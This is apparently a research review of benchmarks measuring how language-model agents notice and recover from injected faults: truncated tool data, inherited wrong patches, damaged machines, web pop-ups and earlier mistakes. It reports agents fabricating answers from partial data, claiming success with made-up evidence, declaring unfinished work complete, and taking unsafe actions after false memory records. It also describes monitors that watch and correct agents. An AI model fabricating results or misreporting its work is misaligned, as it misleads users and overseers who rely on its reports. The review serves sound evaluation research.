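These are shares of all faulted runs, not adjusted for clean success. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer about equally often. When they did not, DeepSeek-V4 asserted a wrong answer about 17 percent of the time (5.5 ÷ 32.4) and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 51 percent of the time (19.0 ÷ 37.1).

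The outcome also varied with the type of fault. The next table pools the four agents.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Agents answered correctly much more often when data was truncated than when permission was denied. They rarely got past a denied permission, partly because Kaynar and colleagues did not let them change the file's permissions. But most agents that failed this way said so, and the user could then look for the data elsewhere. When agents failed on truncated data, they were more likely to give a wrong answer than to report a problem.

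In one task, an agent had to add up the revenue in every row of a dataset. The correct total was $48,750, but because of the fault, the agent received only half of the rows. It added these correctly and reported the result, $32,000, as the total for the whole dataset. This answer was about 34 percent too low because the agent assumed it had all the rows. The label "fabricated" is slightly misleading here, since the agent invented no numbers.

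To detect the error, the agent needed independent information, such as a row count from another tool. Checking the sum or confirming that every figure came from a tool would not have exposed it, and repeating the same call would have returned truncated data again. If the agent had instead been denied access to the file, it would have had no rows to add up, and the missing data would have been obvious.

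The 38.3 percent probably understates how often truncation leads to a wrong answer, because nearly a third of the runs in the denominator contained no truncated data. Of the 324 runs planned with this fault, 17 never triggered it. In another 84, the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. Both effects appear small, however, since fault type accounted for 6.1 percent of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8 percent. Most of the variance is left to other causes, such as chance and differences between tasks.

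### Acceptance on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues propose a mechanism they call "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the faulty data the first time it sees it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on that data. This differs from making up an answer under pressure, after several failed retries have used up most of the agent's steps.

When the fault was persistent, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7 percent of 1,322 runs. The rate was 11.9 percent of 84 runs with two retries and 7.0 percent of 129 runs with three or more. Most agents that kept retrying ended with an honest failure. These results count against the idea that repeated failure leads to fabrication, but they do not show that retrying prevents it, because truncated data never produces a visible failure. Those runs automatically fall into the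 group with the fewest retries and raise its fabrication rate.

Counting only repeats of the faulty call avoids that problem. The agent's call returned truncated or malformed data in 609 runs, and in 554 of them the agent repeated the call at most once. Of those 554 runs, 27.8 percent ended in fabrication. That fits the proposed mechanism, but most of the 554 runs did not end in fabrication, and an agent that noticed the problem might sensibly have tried another tool instead. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to tell whether the extra repeats helped.

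The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Kaynar and colleagues changed only the content of the faulty response, keeping the task, the tool, and the point and duration of the failure the same. The tool returned misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. Four agents made 324 runs with each of the three responses.

| Response from the tool | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
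|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The error message cut fabrication by 19 percentage points compared with partial data, and correct answers rose by nearly as much. Honest failures were about equally common in all three cases. In this experiment, then, agents that knew the data was missing found another route more often instead of giving up more often. The task was equally recoverable in all three cases, so this is a better test of silent faults than the comparison between truncated data and denied permission.

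The size of the effect depended on the agent. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated values in 25 percent of runs with partial data and in none of the runs where a message said the data was unavailable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest agent, the rates were 37 and 33 percent. The message made little difference to this agent, so the proposed mechanism cannot account for most of its wrong answers.

### Stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty results

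In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested four kinds of silent fault other than truncation. Their software records an agent's clean run, then repeats it with one tool response changed. It has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault, including four types of malicious content. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two scaffolds.

To pass after an explicit error, an agent had to acknowledge the problem without making up a result. After a silent fault, it had to flag the defect and not treat the data as reliable. It did not have to finish the task in either case. The table adds up the results for the five configurations, so each type of fault has 50 runs.

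| Fault | Kind | Passed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Tool failure | 43 |
| Server error | Tool failure | 47 |
| Permission denied | Tool failure | 44 |
| Changed field names | Tool failure | 50 |
| Stale data | Defective data | 25 |
| Contradictory data | Defective data | 26 |
| Answer to a different question | Defective data | 23 |
| Empty result without an error | Defective data | 21 |

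In total, the agents passed 184 of 200 runs with tool failures and 95 of 200 with defective data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best agent overall, passed 39 of 40 scenarios with tool failures but 29 of 40 with defective data. Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest on both, passing 26 and 13.

In one stale-data scenario, agents had to give India's current population. Mazumder and Lia replaced the tool's 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. The tool's response included the year, so the agents could have seen that the figure was old. Llama and both versions of Gemini presented it as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it came from 2011 and added a more recent estimate, while GPT-4.1 mini answered with a 2024 figure.

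Mazumder and Lia then gave Llama a scaffold that automatically retried failed calls. It raised the pass counts for timeouts and denied permission from 3 to 10 out of 10 each, and for server errors from 5 to 10. The counts for the four types of defective data changed by at most one. A simple program can recognise an error code and repeat the call, but a call that returns defective data appears to have worked, so the program doesn't repeat it. The perfect scores also depend on the fault clearing on the next call, and a real permission denial usually would not clear.

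Each fault type has only ten scenarios, so small differences mean little. Llama, for example, passed 8 server-error scenarios in the main test but 5 in the baseline for the retry test. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the defective-data scenarios themselves but adapted most of the tool failures from an earlier benchmark, so the two groups of scenarios may differ in more than the presence of an error message. The researchers describe their findings as a hypothesis.

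### From noticing to a correct answer

A fair comparison of faults with and without an error message needs the same task, interrupted at the same point. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this at 167 points from nine real e-commerce workflows. Each agent takes over a partly completed workflow whose latest evidence is correct, silently wrong or replaced by an explicit failure. In a silently wrong case, a profile tool might label someone who mainly watches local football videos as interested in blockchain because one video mentioned it. Calling the tool again returns the correct value, so the agent always has a way to recover.

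Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72 to 83 percent of the tasks when given the correct value, 51 to 56 percent after an explicit failure, and 28 to 40 percent after a silent error. Under silent errors, Claude Opus 4.8 kept the largest share of its success rate with the correct value, at 53 percent, and GLM-5.2 kept the smallest, at 35 percent.

The models noticed between 21 and 34 percent of the silent errors. That is much lower than the 58.8 percent Kraishan found, but Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition of noticing, which required the agent to identify the anomaly and act on it. Even explicit failures met that test only 47 to 59 percent of the time.

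Many of the agents that noticed a silent error never retried the tool that had produced it. Runs in which the agent noticed the error succeeded 65.5 percent of the time when it called the tool again and 38.7 percent of the time when it did not. The agents chose whether to retry, so easier tasks or stronger models could account for part of that difference.

About a third of the agents that noticed the error and called the tool again still failed. Zhang and colleagues read failed runs in which the new call had returned usable evidence, and found that agents made several kinds of mistakes after receiving it. One agent worked out the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then changed its definition of the opening of a broadcast and picked the wrong comment. Another recovered two separate topics and merged them, although the instructions told it to choose one. Others used the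 corrected information but added claims about the customer that no tool had returned.

The kind of error also made a large difference to how often agents noticed it and how often they succeeded. When the false value was a category too broad or too narrow, agents noticed it in 9.9 percent of runs and succeeded in 14.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context, as with the football fan labelled as interested in blockchain. Agents noticed numbers moved into a neighbouring range most often, in 34.2 percent of runs, but succeeded in only 22.4 percent. When the tool had substituted a similar product or person, they noticed in 25.8 percent of runs but succeeded in 50.7 percent.

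## How often do coding agents recover from injected bugs and corrupted repositories?

Coding agents usually fail when they inherit faulty work that looks finished. In the most closely matched comparison, five recent models completed an average of 63.1 percent of programming tasks when they started from the original code, but 22.5 percent when the code already contained another agent's wrong patch.

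A coding agent can face four kinds of fault: a bug planted in the code, a wrong patch from earlier work, a damaged environment with broken dependencies, files or services, or a false report from a test or command. Few of the available studies use handwritten faults. Most start the agent from the state left by a real failed attempt, which is a good test of recovery from wrong patches and a rougher one for damaged environments. The evidence on planted bugs and false test output is indirect. Gupta's GitLab tasks don't provide direct evidence either, because their faults were refused requests, not damage to code.

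### Starting from another agent's wrong patch

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three agents attempt long programming tasks from DeepSWE, an existing benchmark that checks finished code with hidden tests. They kept the attempts that an agent had submitted as complete but that failed those tests. A second agent then received the original request and a repository containing the first agent's changes, without being told that an earlier attempt existed or had failed. The changes were uncommitted, so the second agent could list them and could discard them all to start again.

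This produced 165 faulty starting states from 90 tasks. The median state had changes to nine files and already passed 98.4 percent of the hidden tests. Each agent also attempted the same 90 tasks from the original code, with the same instructions and budget. Some tasks had two or three faulty states, so Li and colleagues first averaged the results within each task.

| Agent | Success from original code | Success from wrong patch | Retained share |
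|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 22% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 51% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 22% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 60% |

Qwen-3.8-Flash was the weakest agent when starting from the original code but the second best when starting from a wrong patch. Li and colleagues also retested Gemini-3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash on only the tasks each had solved from the original code. Starting from the wrong patch, the three agents failed between 63.4 and 79.0 percent of those tasks. Some of these failures are due to chance, because a task counted as solved after one successful run from the original code, but chance cannot explain the large drops across all 90 tasks.

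In 88 of the 165 states, only one to three tests were failing, so many were about as close to working as a repository with one planted bug. But a planted bug is typically a wrong line in code that otherwise works, while these patches often left out part of the request. An agent might find a wrong line more easily than a missing feature, or less easily if no visible test covers the line. Li and colleagues also describe two benchmarks, FeedbackEval and OmniCode, in which agents repair faulty code after receiving test results or other feedback. Those agents already know that something is wrong, so their scores measure how well they repair faults, not whether they notice them.

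### Why the faults stay in place

In every run that started from a wrong patch, the agent checked the inherited changes, but no agent discarded all of them. In 58.9 to 88.2 percent of the failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The same agents passed 72.8 to 88.4 percent of those tests when they wrote the code themselves.

Li and colleagues use the term acceptance bias for the agent's tendency to take the existing work as the definition of the task instead of checking it against the request. The clearest sign is that agents starting from a wrong patch were less likely to edit files that the reference solution changes but the first agent had left alone. They edited at least one such file in only 6.7 to 15.0 percent of runs, compared with 40.5 to 47.9 percent of runs from the original code. They often opened these files without changing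 them.

In one task, Gemini-3.8-Flash had to implement an encryption package, starting from an inherited version that failed 11 hidden tests. It read the changes and ran the package's visible tests, which all passed. It submitted after 43 steps without changing a file, and reported that it had implemented the package. When it started from the original code, it passed all 11 hidden tests. The visible tests were accurate but did not cover what was missing, much as the correct sum of half a dataset did not reveal that the other half was absent.

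Li and colleagues sampled 30 failed runs from each agent. GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of them, while the Gemini, Qwen and GLM agents each did so in at most two. GPT-6-Sol still scored 32 percentage points lower than in its clean runs, so identifying the defect was often not enough.

For three of the agents, runs that kept more of the inherited code succeeded 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points less often than runs that kept less. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't prove that deleting more code would help, because the patches differed in how much needed replacing.

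### Taking over a damaged machine

Agents can do worse when they are told about an earlier failed attempt. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini first failed tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Five other models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, then took over. They did worse than on the original benchmark when they received only the machine as GPT-4o mini had left it, worse still when they also received a summary of its actions, and worst when they received the full list of actions.

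The five models averaged 26.3 percent on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2 percent on Recovery-Bench, or 43 percent of their original score. Part of this drop may come from the choice of tasks, because the Recovery-Bench figure covers only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, while the original figure appears to cover the whole benchmark, including easier tasks. GPT-5 ranked first on Recovery-Bench despite an original score of only 20.2 percent, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the best original score at 34.8 percent, ranked third.

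In a second part of SWE-Residual, Li and colleagues avoided the baseline problem by running agents on the same Terminal-Bench tasks from clean and inherited machines. The inherited machines contained altered files, installed software and, in some cases, running virtual machines. GPT-6-Sol scored 71.4 percent from a clean machine and 36.5 percent from an inherited one. The other four agents scored between 33.3 and 47.6 percent from a clean machine and between 12.7 and 20.6 percent from an inherited one. The five agents kept an average of 42 percent of their clean-machine scores. This part has only 33 states from 21 tasks, so a single task accounts for almost five percentage points.

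In both benchmarks, agents struggle on a machine where earlier work went wrong. Neither benchmark reports results separately for each kind of damage, so their averages don't show which kinds are harder to repair. A missing library might produce an error message at once, while a wrong configuration file might go unnoticed until the final test.

### Why restoring the source files may not be enough

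Suppose an online shop keeps its code in a repository and its product list in a database elsewhere on the same machine. The code reads prices from a column called "price". An agent edits the code to use a new column name, runs a script that renames the column in the database, and upgrades a library. Several tests fail, so the agent uses Git, the version-control system, to restore all the source files.

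Git now reports no changes, but the shop is broken. The old code uses a "price" column that the database no longer has, and the upgraded library is still installed. Tests that passed before the agent started now fail, and nothing in the source files shows why. To recover, the agent has to rename the column back, reinstall the old library version and restart any service still running the new code.

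The same problem can destroy useful progress. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, built a repair task in which part of the completed work was in a database outside the repository. They saved the machine partway through and gave the rest of the job to a fresh agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent failed all five attempts from the original state and all five with the saved source changes but no database. With a snapshot of the full machine, it succeeded in four of five. In the failed attempt, the agent had the database but started the server and declared the task complete without making a change the database still needed.

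Graviet and Shah designed that task to make the database matter. On five ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks, fresh attempts solved 17 of 25 cases, while continuing from snapshots of a first attempt solved only 6 of 25 with the same total number of tokens. The continuing agent had only the tokens left over from the first attempt, and had to spend some of them working out what had already been done. Snapshots also preserved wrong code, which the continuing agent often kept editing instead of reconsidering, as in SWE-Residual. The snapshots came from Daytona, the company where Graviet works, so the unfavourable result is more credible than the favourable one.

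### False information about the project

A false test report leaves the repository intact but gives the agent a wrong belief about it. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, tested a related fault by changing one record in an agent's memory of earlier work. For example, the changed record might list a protected branch of the repository as one that anyone may overwrite. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding cases. The agent should act in 125 of them and stop safely in the other 25.

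The agent handled 80.7 percent of the cases correctly with the correct record and 38.7 percent with the false one, a retained share of 48 percent. Unsafe actions rose from zero to 42.7 percent of cases. Almost all the lost successes were in cases that called for an action, where the success rate fell from 76.8 to 27.2 percent.

Peng and colleagues built a scaffold, also called StateWise, to repair such records. Before the agent acts, the scaffold removes or changes one relevant record at a time and has the model plan again. If the plan changes, the scaffold checks that record against the current environment or asks the developer about it, then corrects the memory and has the model plan again. With this scaffold and the false records, the agent handled 93.3 percent of the cases correctly and took no unsafe actions. That is better than the unassisted agent did with correct records, so the scaffold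 must do more than undo the injected fault, and the 93.3 percent is not purely a recovery rate.

These results show how much damage one false belief can do, but they don't measure how often agents recover from false test output. An agent might trust a test it has just run more than an old note. It could also rerun the test, which would expose a one-off false result but not a permanently broken test.

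### How errors develop without injection

Command output can mislead an agent even without tampering. In one run, GPT-5's command to enter a repository failed without printing anything. GPT-5 assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong directory. The mistake came at step 2, but no error message appeared until step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository.

This run comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps. Seven models, most from 2025, attempted 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in three scaffolds. They succeeded in 610 runs and failed in 1,184. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them and made the final decisions.

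In each failed run, Zhao and colleagues marked the error that decided the outcome, the step after which the agent made no successful correction, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions were about steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The median time for repair, counted from the first point to the second, was one step. In 39 percent of failed runs there was no time for repair, but 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

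The point of no return is judged in hindsight and marks where the agent stopped making useful corrections, not where correction became impossible. A more direct test of whether correction is still possible is to apply a known fix after each step and see whether the tests pass. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) did this with coding runs on real repository issues, but two ways of interpreting the fix gave very different answers.

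Agents recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs. Those runs and the failed ones, each of which contained a deciding error, total about 1,617 runs with an error, of which 27 percent succeeded. That percentage is not comparable with a recovery rate from injected faults, because the agents' own errors varied in severity and arose more often in tasks that were hard for them.

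Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. Visible signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, at 74 and 72 percent. But agents responded to at least one sign in 92 percent of the successful runs and in 37 percent of the failed ones before the point of no return. Part of this difference comes from how Zhao and colleagues counted. A successful run has no point of no return, so the agent has the whole run to respond, while in many failed runs the first sign came too late to count.

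Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* reports a similar pattern in 1,805 runs by eight models. Passed tasks averaged 2.09 errors and failed tasks averaged 2.71. Agents recovered from 95.0 percent of the errors in passed tasks, but a high rate is almost guaranteed there because a run with a serious uncorrected error would not have passed.

Zhao and colleagues attributed 57.9 percent of the deciding errors to agents ignoring, forgetting or misreading information they already had or could have checked, and 32.8 percent to missing knowledge or ability. The most common single cause, at 30.7 percent, was an unchecked assumption about the task or the machine.

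In 24 percent of failed runs, the agent detected a problem but misdiagnosed it and spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing. This type of failure used the most steps, accounting for 39 percent of all those taken after the point of no return. Only 18 percent of failed runs ended soon after that point. In 26 percent of failed runs, the agent at some stage claimed success with made-up evidence, usually at or after the point of no return.

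### Recovery after an automatic intervention

A second model might catch errors that agents miss. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 600 of their runs, half of which had failed. They cut each run off at several points and had a model judge from the steps so far whether the run was already past the point where it could recover. The monitor identified 18.2 percent of the runs that were past that point when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8 percent when it was also given the task's main requirements.

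Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested *Wink*, a monitor that also intervenes, in live coding sessions at Meta. While the agent works, Wink reads its recent steps at fixed intervals and looks for departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and repeated tool-call failures. When it detects one of these problems, it adds corrective advice to the agent's prompt. Nanda and colleagues found such problems in about 29 percent of nearly 43,000 earlier runs.

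Agents recovered in 90.9 percent of 5,194 runs with one intervention and 79.1 percent of 5,360 runs with several. The pooled rate of 84.9 percent is fairer, because a run is more likely to have only one intervention if the first one works.

These rates measure something much narrower than task success. A judge model read up to 15 steps after the intervention and counted a recovery if the agent had stopped the particular misbehaviour and was making clear progress. An agent that kept rereading the same file could stop, be counted as recovered, and still write the wrong code. There is also no comparable rate for agents that received no advice, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had corrected themselves before the advice arrived.

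Nanda and colleagues' controlled comparisons show smaller effects. In one, the monitor flagged misbehaviour in 18.6 percent of 3,864 checks when it only watched, and in 15.1 percent of 4,168 checks when it also gave advice. In another, a 15-day trial, they split live traffic evenly between sessions with and without Wink. With Wink, 5.07 percent of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29 percent without it, and engineers stepped in 4.2 percent less often per session. These averages include sessions in which Wink had nothing to correct, so they understate its effect on the runs that needed help. In a sample of runs that did not recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the advice (37 percent).

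## How often do web and computer-use agents recover from page changes and wrong earlier actions?

On one web benchmark, agents lost about a fifth of their score when pop-ups interrupted them and about half when an ordinary click stopped working as expected. Agents have even more trouble taking over a long task after an earlier step has gone wrong. In the longest of these tests, the best agent completed at most 25.5 percent of tasks, even with three attempts at each.

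When a page changes, the agent's plan is usually still sound, and it only has to find another way to carry it out. But after a wrong action, the files, orders or messages already on the machine may be wrong, and the agent has to work out which it can trust.

### When the page changes

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 149 tasks without disturbances and under six kinds of disturbance. The tasks, such as searching, filling in forms and changing several records at once, took place on ten websites built for the study. At each step, the agent received the current screenshot, the two before it, the page's HTML code and a record of its past actions. It had up to 100 steps per task.

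Scripts checked whether the agent passed certain milestones, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. Each score is the percentage of milestones passed, not tasks completed, so an agent could score 50 percent without completing a task. The table gives the means of the eight models' individual rates.

| Condition | What changed | Checkpoints passed | Retained share | Mean steps |
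|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% | | 62 |
| Altered code | The HTML contained decoys, split text and redundant elements | 49.9% | 93% | 64 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries failed with a probability of 35% | 46.2% | 86% | 67 |
| Altered layout | Text changed size, and elements moved or rotated | 45.8% | 85% | 64 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupted the task | 43.0% | 80% | 73 |
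| Double click, with notice | Some single clicks no longer worked, and the page explained the new rule | 31.3% | 58% | 87 |
| Double click, no notice | The same change without an explanation | 26.2% | 49% | 91 |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition, taking about 7 to 10 steps, so none of the disturbances made the tasks unsolvable.

Requiring a double click lowered scores the most, by 28 percentage points, and was also the least visible change. A single click still selected the item but didn't have the intended effect, so the agent had to infer the new rule from that response. The written notice gave both the cause and the remedy, but recovered only 5 of the 28 points. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 10.5 points and GLM-4.6V's by 0.3. Without the notice, the average run used 91 of the 100 available steps, so many runs must have reached the limit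 or come close to it.

Random click and text-entry failures did much less damage because the agent could try again. Similarly, agents recovered well from tool-call errors that cleared on a retry.

Without the notice, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 56 percent of its score on the clean sites and GPT-5.2 kept 42 percent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the clean sites. Newer models may do better. Commercial websites may be harder than these ones, which an automated pipeline generated and people corrected. Bai and colleagues contrast their approach with WAREX, a 2025 analysis of web agents' reliability that used existing benchmarks instead of purpose-built sites.

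### Interruptions on a phone

After closing a pop-up with one click, an agent is back on the screen it was using. GUI-Robust, an earlier benchmark, inserted a screenshot of a pop-up into a recorded run and showed the agent the correct next screen even if it responded wrongly, so a mistake could never lead it to the wrong screen. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead interrupted agents on a working Android system, where their response determined what happened next.

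For example, a map application might ask for permission to use the phone's location. If the agent accepts, the phone opens its settings page, where the agent has to turn on the permission. If the agent refuses, the application closes. In both cases, the agent then has to return to the task.

The benchmark has 152 tasks in eight widely used applications for shopping, social media, video, navigation and travel. The interruptions fall into five groups:

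- warnings about a low battery or overheating
- lost Wi-Fi connections and switches to mobile data
- application crashes and freezes
- permission requests
- update prompts and feedback forms

Software reads the text on the screen and triggers the interruption when enough chosen keywords appear. The location request, for instance, appears only on a page that looks like the map application's driving page. After each action, a program checks whether the phone has reached the goal state, so the agent can take a detour and still succeed. The agent fails if it declares the task finished too early.

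Chen and colleagues compared success with and without interruptions for UI-TARS-72B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B, two models trained to operate interfaces. Interruptions reduced success by up to 33 percent. This is weak evidence about current general-purpose agents because 33 percent is the largest drop, and both are specialised models released by 2025.

### Taking over after a mistake

The next two studies tested recovery from wrong earlier actions. Agents made these mistakes while attempting tasks, but the experimenters chose which mistakes to use and when the tested agent took over.

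*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark with 1,216 test cases. The cases were built from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. Experts located the step that caused each failure and classified the mistake as one of 11 types. They also corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each history contained a single error.

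In each test, software replays the recorded actions on a fresh copy of the machine and stops zero, one, three or five steps after the mistake. The tested agent then takes over, with the recorded actions presented as its own history. It has 50 steps, including the replayed ones. A judge model reads the agent's output immediately after the takeover and decides whether the agent recognised the mistake. Success means completing the task, and the rates are averages over three runs.

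| Agent | 0 steps after the mistake | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 54.9% | 44.6% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1% | 38.7% | 30.0% | 25.0% | not given |
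| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% | not given |

The first column, which shows takeover at zero steps, may not be a clean baseline, because Bu and colleagues describe it both as coming just after the mistake and as following a history with no mistakes. If the second description is correct, Qwen3-VL-Plus retained 61 percent of its clean success when it took over five steps after the mistake. Otherwise, the study has no clean runs from the same starting points, so we can't calculate how much success the model retained.

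GPT 5.1 noticed about a third of the mistakes both alone and with Jedi-7B, a smaller model that finds where to click on the screen. But adding Jedi-7B raised its success rate five steps after the mistake from 11.2 to 29.1 percent, so the main obstacle here was carrying out the repair rather than noticing the problem. GUI-Owl-7B noticed only 5.9 percent of the mistakes but completed a higher percentage of the tasks at every takeover point, which shows that an agent can also succeed without saying that anything is wrong.

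Agents recovered much less often from bad plans and misjudged progress than from simple execution errors such as a wrong click. A wrong click often produces an unexpected screen straight away, but after an agent chooses the wrong subgoal, the next few screens may look exactly as it expects.

Comparisons between agents are less reliable than comparisons within a row, because the agents use different history formats and Bu and colleagues had to convert the recorded actions for each one.

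### Longer tasks and older mistakes

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, the mistake was at most five steps old at the takeover. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) let up to 25 steps pass before the takeover. Their tasks run on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including email, banking, shopping and a calendar. They made longer workflows by joining existing tasks, with the result of one feeding into the next. The median workflow combined three tasks.

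A program completed each workflow and recorded the correct value at every step. Six agents then attempted the workflows. When an agent failed, Hu and colleagues compared its run with the correct values to find the earliest wrong action the agent never undid. They corrected unrelated mistakes before that point, and human annotators checked the result. This produced 2,250 starting states from 619 failed runs on 100 tasks. The trajectories averaged about 60 steps.

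In one case, an agent miscounted a list of ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. In another, an agent typed a command that never reached the terminal, assumed it was still running, and waited 96 times. Mistakes became evident a median of 17 steps after they happened. In 60 percent of the runs where a mistake became evident, it did so only at the last recorded step.

Each agent took over from its own failures, without a warning that anything was wrong. It had up to 100 further steps and could see only the latest 20 screenshots. Hu and colleagues measured three things:

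- **Awareness.** A judge model read the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the takeover. The agent had to express that something in the earlier work was wrong, but it did not have to identify the exact mistake.
- **Partial credit.** The agent received a weighted score for the task requirements it met.
- **Completion.** The agent had to meet every requirement in at least one of three runs.

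The table shows the range for each agent across six takeover points, from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake. The last column gives completion rates, also with three attempts, when the agents started from scratch on the shorter tasks used to build the workflows.

| Agent | Noticed the mistake | Partial credit | Completed | Completed shorter tasks from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16–32% | 55–69% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
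| Kimi-K3 | 8–19% | 33–42% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19–44% | 24–48% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 22–33% | 16–27% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14–26% | 2–8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14–26% | 3–6% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

The last column is not a baseline for calculating retained shares, because the recovery tasks are longer and each agent faced only tasks it had already failed. GPT 5.5 would probably have scored well below 85 percent on those tasks even from a clean start. Still, Kimi-K3's results show that an agent that completes most ordinary tasks can be poor at noticing its own mistakes.

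The rates for the strongest agents also come from small samples. Only 69 of the 2,250 starting states came from GPT 5.5 and 139 from Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 683 from OpenCUA-72B. GPT 5.5 had about 12 states per takeover point on average, so one more success at a typical point would change its rate at that point by more than eight percentage points. The ranking of the top three agents is uncertain because the samples are small and because each agent took over from different failures.

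Agents that noticed the mistake did only slightly better, passing a program's check of the final result in 15.6 percent of runs, compared with 12.2 percent when they had not noticed it. This check seems to be more lenient than the one for completion, because some of its pass rates are higher than the completion rates in the table. Many agents identified a problem but left the wrong data in place, or repaired it without correcting everything that depended on it. For example, an agent that notices the wrong trophy count still has to change or cancel the order.

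### What recovery examples added

Hu and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn to recover from such mistakes. They made 8,577 training examples from failures on a separate set of 377 tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continued from each mistake with increasingly detailed hints about what had gone wrong, and a teacher model took over if Qwen kept failing. The researchers kept the first continuation that completed the task and removed the hints, so that the trained model would have to detect the mistake without them.

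For comparison, they trained the same model on a matching amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. The first three results in the table use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's own failures and are averaged over all takeover points.

| Training examples | Noticed the mistake | Partial credit | Completed | Completed shorter tasks from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
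| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries from mistakes | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Training on recovery examples improved every measure more than training on successful runs did, but the model still almost never completed a task after a mistake. Training on ordinary successful runs produced about half of the same gain in partial credit, so that half may not come from learning to recover. The gain on tasks started from scratch was much larger in absolute terms than the gain in complete recoveries, probably in part because agents also make mistakes in ordinary runs, and early repairs are easier than those in the recovery test.

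When the trained model took over Kimi-K3's failed runs immediately after the mistake, it completed 16.6 percent of them, compared with 11.6 percent for Kimi-K3. When the models started 20 steps after the mistake, Kimi-K3 completed 23.1 percent and the trained model 15.2 percent.

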